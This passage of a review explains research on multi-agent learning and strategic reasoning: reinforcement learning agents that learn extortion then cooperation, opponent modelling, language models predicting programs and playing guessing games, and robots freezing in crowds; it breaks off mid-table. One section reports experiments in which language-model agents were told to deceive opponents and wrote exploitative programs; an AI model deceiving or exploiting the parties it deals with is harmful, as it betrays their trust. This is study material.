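An agent plays half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed policy, which is defined by five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Tit for tat, for example, cooperates with probability 1 in the first round and after any round in which its co-player cooperated, and with probability 0 otherwise. Weis and colleagues draw all five probabilities at random, so most of the fixed policies make little sense as strategies.

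The agent sees only the moves and its own payoffs, not a label for the kind of co-player it has. Its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay the same during a game, but it can still adapt because the network keeps a running memory of the game and its next move depends on that memory. Researchers call this in-context learning.

### Two ways to train the agents

Weis and colleagues trained some agents with advantage actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning method. The network estimates how much reward the agent will get from each point in the game onward. Training makes an action more likely in similar situations if it turns out better than the estimate, and less likely if it turns out worse. The method treats the co-player as part of the environment.

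For other agents they used a new method, predictive policy improvement. Here the network learns to predict the whole record of a game, including the co-player's moves, the payoffs and the agent's own actions. To choose a move, the agent uses these predictions to simulate the next 15 rounds after each option. It then adjusts its predicted behaviour towards the option that did better:

π(a | x) = p(a | x) · exp(β Q(x, a)) / Z(x)

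Here x is the game so far, p(a | x) is the probability the network predicts for the agent's own action a, and Q(x, a) is the average payoff in the simulations that start with a. Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1, and β, which sets the size of the adjustment, is 0.01.

Suppose the network predicts that the agent will cooperate with probability 0.5, and the simulations give 10 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. The odds of cooperating rise by a factor of exp(0.05), or about 1.05, so the new probability is about 0.51. The agent then plays 20,000 games with the adjusted policy, trains a new network on all the games so far, and adjusts again. If each new network reproduced the latest policy exactly and the difference between the two simulation results stayed at 5, the probability would reach 0.82 after 30 rounds of training. In practice it rises more slowly, because each network is also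 trained on games played with older policies.

The network first trains on 200,000 games between random fixed policies. Weis and colleagues describe the method as a practical approximation of the embedded Bayesian agents in the previous section because the network predicts the agent's own actions along with everything else.

With both methods, the agents learned to cooperate with each other. The researchers repeated the experiment with ten random seeds.

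### How extortion turns into cooperation

The explanation draws on earlier work on learning-aware agents, which take into account that their co-players are learning. In 2018 Foerster and colleagues introduced LOLA, a method in which an agent calculates how its behaviour will change its co-player's next update. M-FOS, from 2022, does not use an explicit model of the co-player. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), M-FOS agents discovered extortion on their own, a decade after William Press and Freeman Dyson described it.

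A simple extorter in this game always defects after its co-player defects, and cooperates with probability 0.8 after its co-player cooperates. If the co-player cooperates in a fraction f of rounds, the extorter cooperates in a fraction 0.8f. The co-player then earns 2 × 0.8f − f = 0.6f per round, and the extorter earns 2f − 0.8f = 1.2f. The co-player therefore maximises its payoff by always cooperating, which earns it 0.6 per round. The extorter then earns 1.2, more than it would get from mutual cooperation.

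Extortion works only on a co-player that adapts. Someone who defects no matter what leaves the extorter with nothing.

When two such extorters meet, each loses 1 from its payoff whenever it cooperates, but raises the probability that the other cooperates next round from 0 to 0.8, which is worth 1.6. Both therefore gain by cooperating more, as long as each returns the other's cooperation more than half the time. Neither can keep an advantage over a co-player that is doing the same thing.

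Weis and colleagues tested each step of this story separately:

1. They trained an agent only against the random fixed policies. Within a single game, it learned to identify its co-player's policy and switch to the best response.
2. They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, earning about 0.9 per round with the predictive method and 1.25 with actor-critic.
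3. They took two extorters and trained them against each other. Both became more cooperative, first within games and then, as training picked up the change, from one game to the next.

The last step was less reliable with actor-critic. In five runs, the agents moved towards cooperation at first, but some later fell back into mutual defection.

In the mixed pool, all of this happens at once. The fixed policies force every agent to keep adapting, which makes it open to extortion by the other learners. Partway through training, the agents tried extortion at the start of a game, and cooperation between learners then rose during the game. The agents mostly defected against fixed policies that did not reward cooperation.

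In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) had found the same progression with two kinds of agent. Their naive learners updated after every batch of games, while their learning-aware agents could observe many batches in a row and see the others change. Groups containing both kinds learned to cooperate, but groups of only learning-aware agents remained in mutual defection, across 32 seeds. Without naive learners, no agent could see its behaviour change anyone else's.

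Meulemans and colleagues also explained why LOLA sometimes fails. A LOLA agent that anticipates only a few of its co-player's updates learns to cooperate with another LOLA agent, but one that anticipates many treats its co-player as a naive learner and tries to extort it. When two agents of the second kind play each other, each insists on the larger share and both earn little.

### Telling the agents who they face

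Weis and colleagues ran two further versions of the experiment, and both ended in mutual defection. In one, they removed the fixed policies, so each agent trained only against another learner. In the other, they kept the mixed pool but told each agent at the start of the game what it was facing. The agent received the policy's actual probabilities if it faced a fixed policy, and a marker if it faced a learner.

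An agent that is told which fixed policy it faces, or that it faces another learner, doesn't have to work this out during the game. It can learn a separate way of playing for each case, and its play against learners then develops much as it would if the fixed policies weren't there. If it never adapts to a learner within a game, the learner can't gain by rewarding its cooperation.

These agents never have common knowledge of rationality. They don't know their co-player's payoffs, or whether it is pursuing any goal, and half the time it isn't. Giving them certainty on this point made them worse off, which fits the theory for a game with a known last round. Players with common knowledge of rationality would defect in round 100, because nothing comes after it. They would have no reason to cooperate in round 99 either, and so on back to the start. But an agent that might be facing something like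 tit for tat has a reason to cooperate early.

The marker in this experiment stays the same whatever the learner does, so it gives the learner no incentive to cooperate. DupocBot, by contrast, cooperates because it can read its co-player's code, which changes if the co-player's policy does. The experiment is therefore not enough to conclude that agents generally cooperate better when they know less.

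In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) also tested the effect of identifying co-players, using populations of 32 agents that chose their own partners. When agents saw only their partner's last move, also showing them the partner's identity reduced mutual cooperation to below 30 percent of interactions. When they saw the partner's last five or ten moves, cooperation stayed above 50 percent, and showing the identity made no significant difference.

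The cause there was different. A defector only had to learn to exploit the one partner it had picked, but a cooperator attracted many partners and had to learn to retaliate against each exploiter separately. Seeing a longer history let agents judge partners by their behaviour instead. This did not happen for Weis and colleagues, whose labelled agents still defected even though they could see the entire game.

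The experiment by Weis and colleagues leaves a lot unsettled. The networks are tiny, with a memory of 128 numbers, and they play a single game. The researchers consider 100 rounds a reasonable stand-in for an endless game when networks are this small. A larger network might learn to count the rounds and defect near the end, and cooperation could then break down in earlier rounds too.

The agents also have no way to abstain, even in the first few rounds, when they have almost no evidence about their co-player. They default to whatever opening training has favoured, which for part of training was attempted extortion. The experiment therefore can't show whether they would decline to play with a co-player whose policy they couldn't predict.

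### Cooperating with a copy and exploiting a learner

An agent that learns to cooperate this way may still take advantage of others. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to act as a learning rule. After every 20-round match, the network updates the agent's policy based on the agent's own experience, without access to the co-player's policy or payoffs.

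In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent and a naive learner both began by cooperating about half the time. After 50 matches, the naive learner was cooperating in 92.9 percent of rounds and the agent in 16.4 percent. The agent had to change its own behaviour gradually to get the naive learner to cooperate this often. When Lee and colleagues had the agent use its final policy from the first match on, the naive learner cooperated only 14.1 percent of the time.

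Two copies of the same agent cooperated in 99.8 percent of rounds by the end. So a designer who tests such an agent only against copies of itself would miss how it treats a co-player that simply adapts to that treatment.

### When it helps to model the other agent

A model of a co-player is useful only if it contains something the agent doesn't already know. Petran and Edelkamp (2026), in *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, studied two agents competing for seven pieces of food on a grid, where each can see only its surroundings. They gave one version of their learning agent a model that predicts where the opponent is heading, and compared it with a version that had no such model. In the settings where both versions trained well, the model made this much difference to the food collected:

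| Opponent | Thick fog | Thin fog |
|---|---|---|
| The forager it trained against | +0.64 | +0.41 |
| A forager new to the policy | +0.31 | +0.52 |
| A tracker that races to the food nearest the agent | +0.12 | +0.02 |

Without the model, the agent would have to guess where a forager is going. A tracker's destination depends on where the agent itself is going, which the agent already knows, so Petran and Edelkamp expected the model to add little against the tracker, and they found that it added little.

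These differences are small and come from only three seeds, and the result for the new forager in thick fog varied by as much as its average. The model's earlier training, though not the policy's, had included that forager, so it was not entirely new.

An agent that relies on a model of its co-player can do worse than one without a model if the model stops working. When Petran and Edelkamp blanked out the model's predictions in games against the training opponent in thick fog, the agent went from 0.64 ahead of the version without a model to 0.47 behind it. Some of that drop may have come from the unfamiliar blank input. In settings where the version without a model was hard to train, however, the agent kept much of its advantage after the blanking, even against the tracker, because the model had mainly helped by making training more stable.

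What an agent should predict also varies from game to game. In *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026) compared methods that predict an opponent's next action, its observations or the future state of the game. Predicting future states worked well in a foraging game where agents could see everything. In a predator-prey game with limited vision, it did worse in one setting than using no opponent model. The researchers got steadier results by training four predictors, including one for the agent's own future rewards, and letting the agent learn how much weight to give each.

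Networks may also learn to model a co-player's policy without a dedicated component, as the agents of Weis and colleagues did. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) reports this for agents working with unfamiliar teammates. According to *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025), the condition for this is that the agent can influence what its teammate does.

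Testing whether a partner will adapt can lower an agent's results. *ConventionPlay* (2026) trains agents to probe a new partner by departing from its current convention, to see whether it will follow them to a better one. When some conventions were better than others, this improved results by 10 to 50 percent with partners that could adapt, and reduced them by up to 5 percent with partners that couldn't. Probing therefore looks worthwhile, provided that a failed probe does no lasting harm.

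### Co-players unlike those in training

All of these agents depend on having trained with suitable co-players. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues found that every method they compared generally did worse against opponents it hadn't trained with. In *Beyond Static Evaluation* (2026), where language models wrote and refined game strategies, one method won 78 percent of games against its five training opponents and 34 percent against five new ones.

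*Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) argues that in games with hidden information, existing methods fail to model even opponents that never change their strategy.

Training against only one kind of co-player can also teach an agent a dangerous policy. Lee and colleagues entered their agent in a tournament of Chicken. Two of its rivals, M-FOS and a related method, SHAPER, had trained only against naive learners, which can be taught to give way, and both kept going straight. Lee and colleagues' agent didn't yield to them, so most of those rounds ended in a crash, which earns both players nothing. M-FOS and SHAPER also scored lowest in the tournament when playing against copies of themselves.

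A network whose training left out its co-player's policy gets no warning of the gap, just like a Bayesian learner whose prior leaves out that policy. Larger models can have this problem too. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) reports that a language model trained for a hiding game scored 38.3 as seeker against one simple opponent and −8.6 against GPT-5.4.

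## Language models that read each other's code or guess each other's numbers

A language model can predict what a co-player will do before the first move by reading the co-player's source code, or by drawing on what its training data contain about how people and programs play a game. Its prediction is an informed guess, which may be wrong. DupocBot instead proves what the co-player will do, and GroundedFairBot runs the co-player's program.

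### Predicting a program from its code

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well language models can tell from a program's code whether it will cooperate. They took 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public Python library. For each one, a model had to predict whether the program would cooperate in all ten rounds against a co-player that always cooperates. The researchers then ran the program to find the right answer.

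A program named after tit for tat gives itself away, so Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also made two altered versions of the code. In the masked version, they removed the comments and replaced the name of each strategy with a neutral label. In the obfuscated version, they replaced every name, including those of variables and functions, with a meaningless string. The logic stayed the same. These are some of the accuracies, in percent:

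| Model | Original code | Masked | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6 | 88.0 | 84.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6 | 84.2 | 83.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1 | 85.1 | 83.8 |
| Kimi K2 | 86.7 | 85.9 | 83.0 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 82.2 | 78.8 | 68.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.1 | 75.1 | 65.6 |

The first two models reason at length by default, and the researchers prompted the others to reason step by step. This made a large difference for some of them. Mistral Small, for example, got 40.2 percent of the original programs right without the prompt and 79.7 percent with it.

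The strongest models seem to have followed the code's logic, since they lost only a few points when the names were removed. The two weakest models in the table lost 13 and 10 points, so they probably relied more on the names.

All the models were less accurate on programs that randomise, but some of these errors are unavoidable. A program that defects with probability 0.05 in each round cooperates in all ten rounds about 60 percent of the time. Even the best possible prediction, that it always cooperates, would therefore be wrong in about 40 percent of runs.

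Newer models have replaced all of those in the test, so 88 percent is probably well below what the best models can do today. But the task is easier than the one an agent faces in a real program game, because the co-player in the test always cooperates and no program has to predict anyone. To play like FairBot, a model would have to work out what another program does against the model's own program, which may itself be trying to predict the other program.

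An agent that relied on predictions with 88 percent accuracy would also be less safe than DupocBot, which never cooperates with a defector. If the agent cooperated whenever a model predicted that its co-player would cooperate, and the model was wrong equally often about cooperators and defectors, about one defector in eight would exploit the agent. The benchmark allows only two answers, so it can't show whether models recognise the programs they are likely to get wrong, where an agent might want to abstain.

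### Programs that models write for each other

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had two agents, both running Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. Each agent described a strategy in words and then implemented it in Python. The programs received each other's code and played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent could then read its opponent's latest program and rewrite its own, until both had submitted ten versions.

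The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to deceive when it helped. They repeated each pairing ten times. They also ran the experiment with the Coin Game, in which two players collect coins on a grid and a player loses points when the other takes a coin of that player's colour.

In both games, the first programs made the most use of the opponent's code, and later ones used it much less. But the agents were still reacting to each other. A GPT-4o judge classified only 9.9 percent of the later programs as unrelated to the opponent's previous one. The agents read the opponent's code between matches and built their response into the next version, so the program needed to read less of it during the match.

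In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler over time and settled on variants of tit for tat. Such a program doesn't need its co-player's code, because over ten rounds it can respond to the co-player's moves. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about program equilibrium in one-shot games, and it doesn't show whether a model would write a program like DupocBot or GroundedFairBot for such a game. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also point out that tit for tat is common in training data.

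The Coin Game has no such famous solution, and the programs generally grew more complex in that game. One agent instructed to deceive wrote a program that tried out each possible move, assumed the opponent would reply greedily, and picked the move with the best result.

Agents instructed to deceive did not do much better than their opponents. When the researchers simulated populations in which more successful types become more common, plain payoff maximisers took over in the Coin Game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, populations of cooperative agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable.

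A language model can also read its co-players' programs during the game. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses models this way, as "approximate interpreters" of those programs.

### Strategies written in prose

A strategy doesn't have to be code if a language model is reading it. Glass describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code. Analysing the code was so hard that the top three programs ignored it and played at random. An entrant today would probably ask an AI to summarise the code, so Glass has the players exchange summaries directly.

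In the resulting game, one player has 60 units of money and either shares them equally with the other or takes everything. Each player's strategy is a short document in plain English, and a language model reads both documents and works out what the first player's strategy implies. Glass wrote up nine strategies and had Claude Opus 4.6 decide all 81 cases, including each strategy against itself. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with 79 of these decisions and Claude Fable 5 with 78, although Fable 5's safety filter blocked eight cases by mistake and an older model decided those.

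One strategy, Mirror, shares if and only if the other player would share with it. When Mirror meets itself, this rule doesn't settle what to do, and the language model picked sharing. Glass points out that this outcome comes from the model that interprets the strategies, not from the strategies themselves. The model acts much like a shared reflective oracle. Two agents that each used their own model would have no guarantee that both models resolved the ambiguity in the same way.

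Three models that agree on at least 93 percent of cases might well do so. But agreement is different from accuracy. Running a program shows what it does, whereas what a prose strategy does depends entirely on how its reader interprets it. The nine documents also state their rules openly, so documents written to mislead would be a harder test.

Players in this game benefit from writing clearly, because a player loses about five times as much when another player wrongly refuses to share with it as when it shares by mistake. Glass assumes that each extra unit of money is worth less the more a player has, so v units are worth ln(1 + v). Taking everything instead of sharing is then worth an extra 0.68, while receiving a share is worth 3.43. Mirror finished first of the nine, and a strategy that always takes finished last.

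### Guessing two-thirds of the average

An agent often has no code or prose describing what its co-player will do. It knows only what kind of co-player it faces, and it has to judge how far that co-player will reason. Economists have long studied this kind of judgment with a guessing game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two-thirds of the average wins.

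Level-k reasoning predicts a series of guesses. Players at level 0 pick at random, so their numbers average 50. A level 1 player expects this and guesses two-thirds of 50. A level 2 player expects everyone else to be at level 1, and so on. At level k, the guess is 50 × (2/3)^k:

| Level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 50 | 33.3 | 22.2 | 14.8 | 9.9 | 0 |

In the Nash equilibrium, everyone guesses 0. Repeatedly deleting weakly dominated guesses also leads to 0. The average can't be above 100, so the target can't be above 66.7. If nobody guesses more than that, the target can't be above 44.4, and so on.

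People usually stop well short of this. In an experiment Rosemarie Nagel published in 1995, first guesses averaged 36.7. In a large group with that average, the target is about 24.5, so a guess of 0 loses to a guess of 20. The best guess depends on what the player believes about the others.

The exception is a game with only two players. The lower number is then always closer to the target, so 0 can never lose, and a player who sees this can choose it without any belief about its opponent.

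### Guesses against people and against AIs

Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, put the guessing game to 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each model received three versions of the prompt, which differed only in the opponents: humans, "other AI models" or "AI models like you". Kim collected 50 answers per model for each version, or 4,200 in total. These are the median guesses of five of the models:

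| Model | Against humans | Against other AIs | Against AIs "like you" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 17 | 5 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19 | 8.25 | 3.25 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Of the 28 models, 21 guessed clearly lower against AIs than against humans. Their typical guess against humans was about 20, and 12 of them had a median guess of 0 against both kinds of AI.

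A guess of 20 against humans is quite good, since it is much closer to the target in Nagel's experiment than 0 is. A model that guesses 20 may have identified 0 as the equilibrium and predicted that people rarely play it, so the guess does not show that the model can reason only two steps ahead.

Guessing 0 works less well against other AIs. If all 28 models had entered one contest with their median guesses against other AIs, the average would have been 7.8 and the target 5.2. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have won by guessing 5, and the 13 models that guessed 0 would have lost. Those 13 either overestimated the other models or gave the equilibrium answer without predicting anyone.

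### Do the guesses show self-awareness?

Kim describes the 21 models as self-aware and concludes that they consider themselves more rational than other AIs, and other AIs more rational than humans. Kim means this functionally and makes no claim about consciousness, but the models' guesses still don't support the conclusion.

In this study, a model counts as self-aware mainly if it guesses lower against AIs than against humans. It could do that by using different stereotypes about people and machines, without representing itself. GPT-4.1 Nano always guesses 0, so it doesn't count as self-aware by this standard.

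The phrase "like you", the only wording that refers to the model itself, made little difference. Across the 21 models, guesses against other AIs and guesses against AIs "like you" differed by a median of 0 points and a mean of 1.15 points.

The statistics are also partly circular. Kim selected the 21 models because they guessed lower against AIs than against humans, then reported that all 21 did so. The selection also excluded models whose median guess was higher against AIs "like you" than against other AIs. Of the seven excluded models, four had a higher average guess against AIs "like you" than against other AIs. Across all 28 models, 23 had a lower one. The tendency seems real, but it is small, and Kim acknowledges that it may depend on the prompt's wording.

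A more basic problem is that a model that recognised its opponents as copies of itself would have no reason to guess lower, because copies that all pick the same number tie, whatever the number is. A lower guess suggests that the model expects AIs "like you" to reason further than other AIs, and complimenting the opponents' reasoning would have the same effect.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, recognising a copy can change the best action. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a score from 0 to 100 percent for how similar their co-player was to them, then had them play a single round of the game. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, all the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time. With a score, six of the nine always defected at 0 percent, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 percent, and always cooperated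 at 100 percent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 percent of the time when the score was 80 percent, but stopped cooperating as the score rose further.

In their written reasoning, some models treated the score as the probability that the co-player would choose the same action as they did. They then had to assume what the co-player would do otherwise, and most often they assumed it would defect. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a score of b, cooperating is then worth 3b and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better if b is above 1/3. A few models assumed that the co-player would otherwise do the opposite of what they did, which raises the threshold to 5/7.

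Kundu and colleagues define an equilibrium concept based on this kind of reasoning. A player who considers changing its strategy expects the co-player to make the same change with probability b. If b is 0, this is a Nash equilibrium, and if b is 1, both players choose the strategy that is best for them if both use it. With the payoffs above, a player who switches from cooperating to defecting with probability d expects a payoff of 3 + (2 − 3b)d − bd². Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if b is at least 2/3.

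The score's effect depended little on which tasks the researchers used to compute it, and Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores that reflected only random noise. When models compared their own reasoning with a co-player's and judged the similarity themselves, they generally judged it to be high. So telling a model that its co-player is similar can change what it does, but that is not evidence that the model can accurately judge how similar they are.

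### Do models play at a fixed level?

Teo (2026) argues in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* that training sets a model's level of reasoning for each type of game, and that the model keeps to this level however the game develops. Teo tested Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, and varied the sampling temperature, compression, training and wording, for 360 combinations in all. The models played the guessing game once in groups of 30 and a public goods game for ten rounds in groups of four.

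In the public goods game, each of four players gets 20 tokens per round and chooses how many to put in a common pot. Each token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to every player. In an earlier experiment with 96 people, contributions fell by an average of 0.91 tokens per round. Contributions from models of every size rose, by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens per round. The largest model almost always kept contributing in the last round, even when told in the prompt that it was the last.

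When Teo told the model how much the other players contributed on average, it gave more if they gave more, to about the same degree as people do. Teo concludes that the model has a rule for responding to others but doesn't update its beliefs during the game.

That may be true, but part of the result could come from the setup. Each model played with copies of itself that had the same settings. If the copies contribute steadily, a model has little to update on, whereas people in a mixed group see others giving less than they do.

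Steady contributions also may not reflect a level of reasoning at all. A contributed token returns only 0.4 to the player who gives it, so a player at level 1 or higher who wants as many tokens as possible should contribute nothing. A model that keeps contributing may just have learned in training that sharing is good. Teo found that models trained to follow instructions contributed more at the start than models without this training.

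The evidence from the guessing game is even weaker. Larger models guessed lower only if one leaves out two of the six sizes, and four guesses would fall in that order by chance one time in 24. One of the exceptions was the largest model, which guessed 44.4 at every temperature. That guess falls between level 0 and level 1 in the level-k table, but it also equals 100 × 2/3 × 2/3, so the model may have started from the highest possible guess and multiplied by 2/3 twice.

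The other exception was the model with 3 billion parameters. It guessed about 44.5 when its weights were compressed to eight bits and about 0.9 when they were compressed to four. Since compression surely doesn't make a model reason more deeply, a guess near 0 isn't by itself evidence of deep reasoning.

Other studies support parts of Teo's account. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), ten of eleven models also failed to reproduce the decline in people's contributions. But Teo notes that the models did switch to defecting in the last round in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), a benchmark with 25 models and 38 games. Teo suggests that this ability appears only in models more capable than the ones in the experiment. According to *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning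 of Large Language Models* (2024), even models that do badly in a single round can improve with enough feedback.

Models can also revise their beliefs about an opponent, though not reliably. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) follows what a model writes about its opponent during repeated games. The model learned to cooperate when it correctly identified tit for tat, but in almost half the rounds against that strategy, it ended up with the wrong idea of its opponent. Identifying the opponent mattered less when defecting was the best response, because the model tended to defect when unsure.

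### What people expect of language models

People also have to guess how language models will play. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had 72 students play a three-player guessing game for a £3 prize. Each student played once against two other students and later once against ChatGPT and Claude.

| | Against two students | Against two language models |
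|---|---|---|
| Average guess | 29 | 23 |
| Share guessing 0 | 4.2% | 15.3% |

Half of the students guessed lower against the models than against other students, and 38 percent guessed higher. Of the 11 students who guessed 0 against the models, six said the models could reason their way to 0. Four expected the models to cooperate by all choosing 0 and sharing the prize, although any other number would have worked equally well.

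Every student faced the models last, so practice may account for some of the difference. In three of the four sessions, students had already played several versions of the game before they played the relevant version against other students. In those sessions, the gap between the averages was only 4.1 points and not statistically significant. The share of students guessing 0 still rose from 5.6 to 16.7 percent, but this increase was only borderline significant.

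The students who guessed 0 were wrong about the models. Barak and Costa-Gomes had given the same game to ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, and both chose 50. But the mistake did not hurt the students, because any number below 50 beats two guesses of 50 in this game.

A player who expects two opponents to choose the same number can always guess 0 safely. If both choose y, the target is 4y/9, which is closer to 0 than to y. A student could therefore have chosen 0 just by assuming that two chatbots would give the same answer, without any opinion on how well language models reason. Here too, it matters whether a player treats its opponents' choices as correlated. The students' stated reasons suggest that few of them thought this way, but we can't rule it out from the guesses alone.

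### Telling memory from prediction

A language model might also guess 0 because game theory textbooks give 0 as the answer. Kim's prompt even calls the game "Guess 2/3 of the Average". In an earlier paper, *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), Teo argues that models recall the solutions of well-known games from their training data instead of computing them. Teo proposes four tests of this idea, such as rewording the game to see if the answer changes, but does not run them.

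Kim's results count against the simplest version of this explanation, because a model that only repeated the textbook answer would guess 0 against humans too, as GPT-4.1 Nano did. But textbooks also report how people tend to guess, so a model might have memorized one number for humans and another for perfectly rational players.

To separate memory from prediction, researchers need cases where the two lead to different guesses. They could tell the model what the others will guess, or ask it to predict this first, and then check whether its own guess fits. They could also change the multiplier. In a large group, the guesses would be:

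| Version of the game | From memory | From a prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier 2/3, others average 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Multiplier 1/2, others average 60 | 0 | 30 |
| Multiplier 4/3, others average 60 | 0 or 100 | 80 |

A two-player version of the guessing game can't separate solving the game from predicting the opponent, because 0 is the best guess whatever the opponent does. *Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames* (2025) rewords a two-player game so that models can rely less on textbook analyses. A model that still answers 0 may have worked out the solution, but it didn't need to predict anyone, so the paper's results are limited as evidence of prediction. *The Influence of Human-inspired Agentic Sophistication in LLM-driven Strategic Reasoners* (2025) also uses the two-player game.

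*Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to the right design. It presents the game as a forecast of stock market sentiment or of viewers' ratings for a new show, and varies the multiplier, the range of numbers and the prize. These changes make the textbook answer harder to recognise. But the prompts describe the other players only as "several other participants", so a researcher still can't tell which guess fits the model's beliefs.

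In *BehaviorBench* (2026), models play against records of real people's guesses. A model that guesses 0 from memory loses whenever people guess much higher, so the benchmark rewards good predictions of people. It can't show whether a model makes these predictions by reasoning or by remembering published results, though this may not matter for an agent whose only goal is to win.

In *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead treat a guess as more rational the closer it is to the equilibrium. By this measure, a model that correctly expects an average of 30 and guesses 20 is less rational than one that guesses 0 and loses.

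Barak and Costa-Gomes used most of the needed design, but with students rather than language models. They asked the students to predict each other's guesses and checked whether the students' own guesses were consistent with these predictions. When shown the guesses of eight computer players, 59 of the 72 students responded correctly. In the two-player games, where 0 is the best guess whatever the other player chooses, only 16 students ever chose it. None of the language-model studies discussed here appears to combine these checks with a disguised game.

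Even then, the belief a model states may not be the one that guides its choice. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) trained simple statistical models, called probes, on the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B during games. The probes estimated things the model couldn't see, such as an opponent's strategy or hidden card. In four of five tasks, these estimates were more accurate than the model's own answers when asked.

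The models did not make good use of this information. Choosing the best action given the probes' estimates would have raised their payoffs in about 95 percent of games. Adding the estimates to the prompt affected the models' choices more, but did not consistently raise their payoffs. An agent predicting a language model therefore can't assume that the model will play a best response to its stated beliefs, or even to its internal estimates.

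## Robots and driverless cars that stop when they cannot predict others

A robot that can't predict the people around it can stop, whereas a player in the guessing game has to name a number, however little it knows about the others. But a robot that stops whenever it is unsure may never get across a busy room, even though stopping seems like the safe choice.

*Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the freezing robot problem. Once a robot's surroundings are complicated enough, its planning software rates every path forward as unsafe. The robot then freezes or takes pointless detours, although there is usually a way through.

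### How a robot runs out of safe paths

The planners that freeze work in a loop:

1. Observe where each person is and how fast they are moving.
2. Predict each person's path separately, along with the area around it where the person might be.
3. Look for a path to the goal that avoids all of these areas.
4. Take the first step, then start again with new observations.

The areas in step 2 grow as the planner looks further ahead, because each extra second adds uncertainty. Suppose a robot 0.5 metres wide is heading for a 1.5-metre gap between two people and will reach it in four seconds. If each person might drift sideways at 0.15 metres per second, the planner has to allow 0.6 metres on each side. That leaves 0.3 metres, which is too narrow for the robot, and in a crowd the same calculation can rule out every gap.

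Many researchers have tried to fix this by predicting each person better, which helps if the crowd isn't too dense. If the drift is only 0.05 metres per second, 1.1 metres of the gap remain and the robot gets through. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, showed that better prediction fails when the crowd is dense enough. If the gap between the two people is only 0.4 metres, the robot doesn't fit, even if it knows exactly where everyone will walk.

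More generally, the planner chooses the robot's path f_R to minimise a cost

c(f_R, f_1, …, f_n),

which combines the length of the path with penalties for hitting anyone. The other paths, f_1 to f_n, are fixed. Each additional person takes up space and nobody ever frees any, so the lowest possible cost can only stay the same or rise.

Trautman accepts in his thesis that more precise predictions prevent freezing in sparser crowds, so he and Krause slightly overstated their case when they concluded that uncertainty about individuals has "little to do with" freezing.

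### Predicting that people will make room

People get through crowds because they adjust to each other. If the two people in the example each step aside by 0.2 metres, the gap grows from 0.4 to 0.8 metres. The planner misses this because it predicts their paths as if the robot weren't there.

A robot could instead assume that everyone will give way to whatever path it picks. Trautman rejects this because it would make the robot obnoxious and possibly dangerous. Such a robot would resemble the agents that learned to keep going straight in Chicken because their training partners always yielded.

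Trautman instead treats the robot as one more member of the crowd and predicts all the paths together:

p(f_R, f_1, …, f_n | z) = ψ · p(f_R | z_R) · p(f_1 | z_1) ⋯ p(f_n | z_n) / Z

Here z is the observations so far, and each p(f_i | z_i) is a separate prediction for one person. Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The new part is ψ, which makes combinations of paths less likely if they bring anyone too close together. For each pair at each moment, ψ contains a factor of 1 − α exp(−d²/2h²), where d is the distance between them, h sets the safety margin and α sets the strength of the effect. If α is 0.99, the factor is 0.01 when two paths meet and about 0.87 when they are 2h apart.

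With invented numbers, the three main possibilities for the narrow gap might compare like this:

| What happens | Relative probability of the separate paths | ψ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot goes through and nobody moves | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
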